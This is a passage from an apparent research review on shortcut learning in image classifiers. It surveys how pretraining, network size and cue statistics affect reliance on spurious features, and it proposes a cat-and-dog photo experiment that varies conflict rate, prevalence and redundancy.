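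Hermann and colleagues froze an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and trained only a new last layer on their altered Waterbirds images. Pretraining helped, but the size and clarity of the background still affected how often the network classified images by the bird.

Network size has no consistent effect either. Lynch and colleagues found that larger networks sometimes did better on their dog pictures, but not with every training method. In Bell and Sagun's balanced data, widening a ResNet-18 lowered the amplification factor almost to 1. They relate this to an earlier finding that larger networks typically rely more on a cue when the groups are unbalanced, but that extra size starts to help as the groups approach balance.

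*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that much larger models, which process both images and text, also use shortcuts. It includes a controlled test with 400 training examples, in which one feature always matches the label and another appears in 10% of positive examples and 90% of negative ones. At test time, the second feature becomes more common in positive examples. The test was meant to check whether an interpretability method identifies the features a model uses. Because the training correlations are fixed, it cannot show how reliance changes as a cue becomes less reliable or less common.

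The agreement rate is harder to define for large models because a cue may be unrelated to the label in the 400 examples used for adaptation but strongly related to it in the pretraining data, or the reverse. An experimenter who controls only the adaptation data therefore has only partial control over the correlation.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies conflict rate, prevalence and redundancy separately in one natural dataset. Wang and colleagues varied prevalence, but with planted cues. Hermann and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues used photographs, but put an informative background in every image.

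The missing experiment could use a large collection of cat and dog photographs, with two cues labelled by people in every image. One cue might be the setting (a sofa for cats, grass for dogs, or neither), and the other an accessory (a toy for cats, a lead for dogs, or neither). The experimenter would then draw training sets of equal size from the collection without altering the images. The table gives five possible sets of 100,000 images, assuming that the animal always determines the label.

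| Cues | Prevalence | Conflict rate where present | Images contradicting a cue | Remaining information | Relative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 100% | 5% | 5,000 | 0.29 bits | 0.19 |
| Setting | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 0.08 bits | 0.04 |
| Setting | 20% | 5% | 1,000 | 0.86 bits | 0.84 |
| Both, wrong on the same images | 100% | 5% each | 5,000 | 0.29 bits | 0.19 |
| Both, wrong independently | 100% | 5% each | 9,750 | 0.12 bits | 0.10 |

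The second and third sets contain the same number of contradicting images but differ greatly in how much information the animal adds beyond the cue. If a network does equally badly on both, the number of exceptions matters more than prevalence, and the doubters' main argument is weak. If it does well only on the third set, low prevalence does protect the harder feature. The last two sets have equally strong cues and differ only in redundancy. The gradient calculation predicts that cues that fail independently will slow learning more than cues that fail together, even though more images contradict at least one of them.

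Each set would need a control in which the cues are just as common but unrelated to the label. The experimenter would measure worst-group accuracy and decoded accuracy, starting from random and from pretrained weights.

The main obstacle is finding enough natural exceptions. Joshi and colleagues had only 500 per class, and the first set in the table needs 5,000. Selecting images by setting also changes other properties, since cats on grass may be smaller in the frame, in brighter light or partly hidden. The experimenter would have to match the groups on these properties or generate the rare images, as Lynch and colleagues did, which makes the data less natural.
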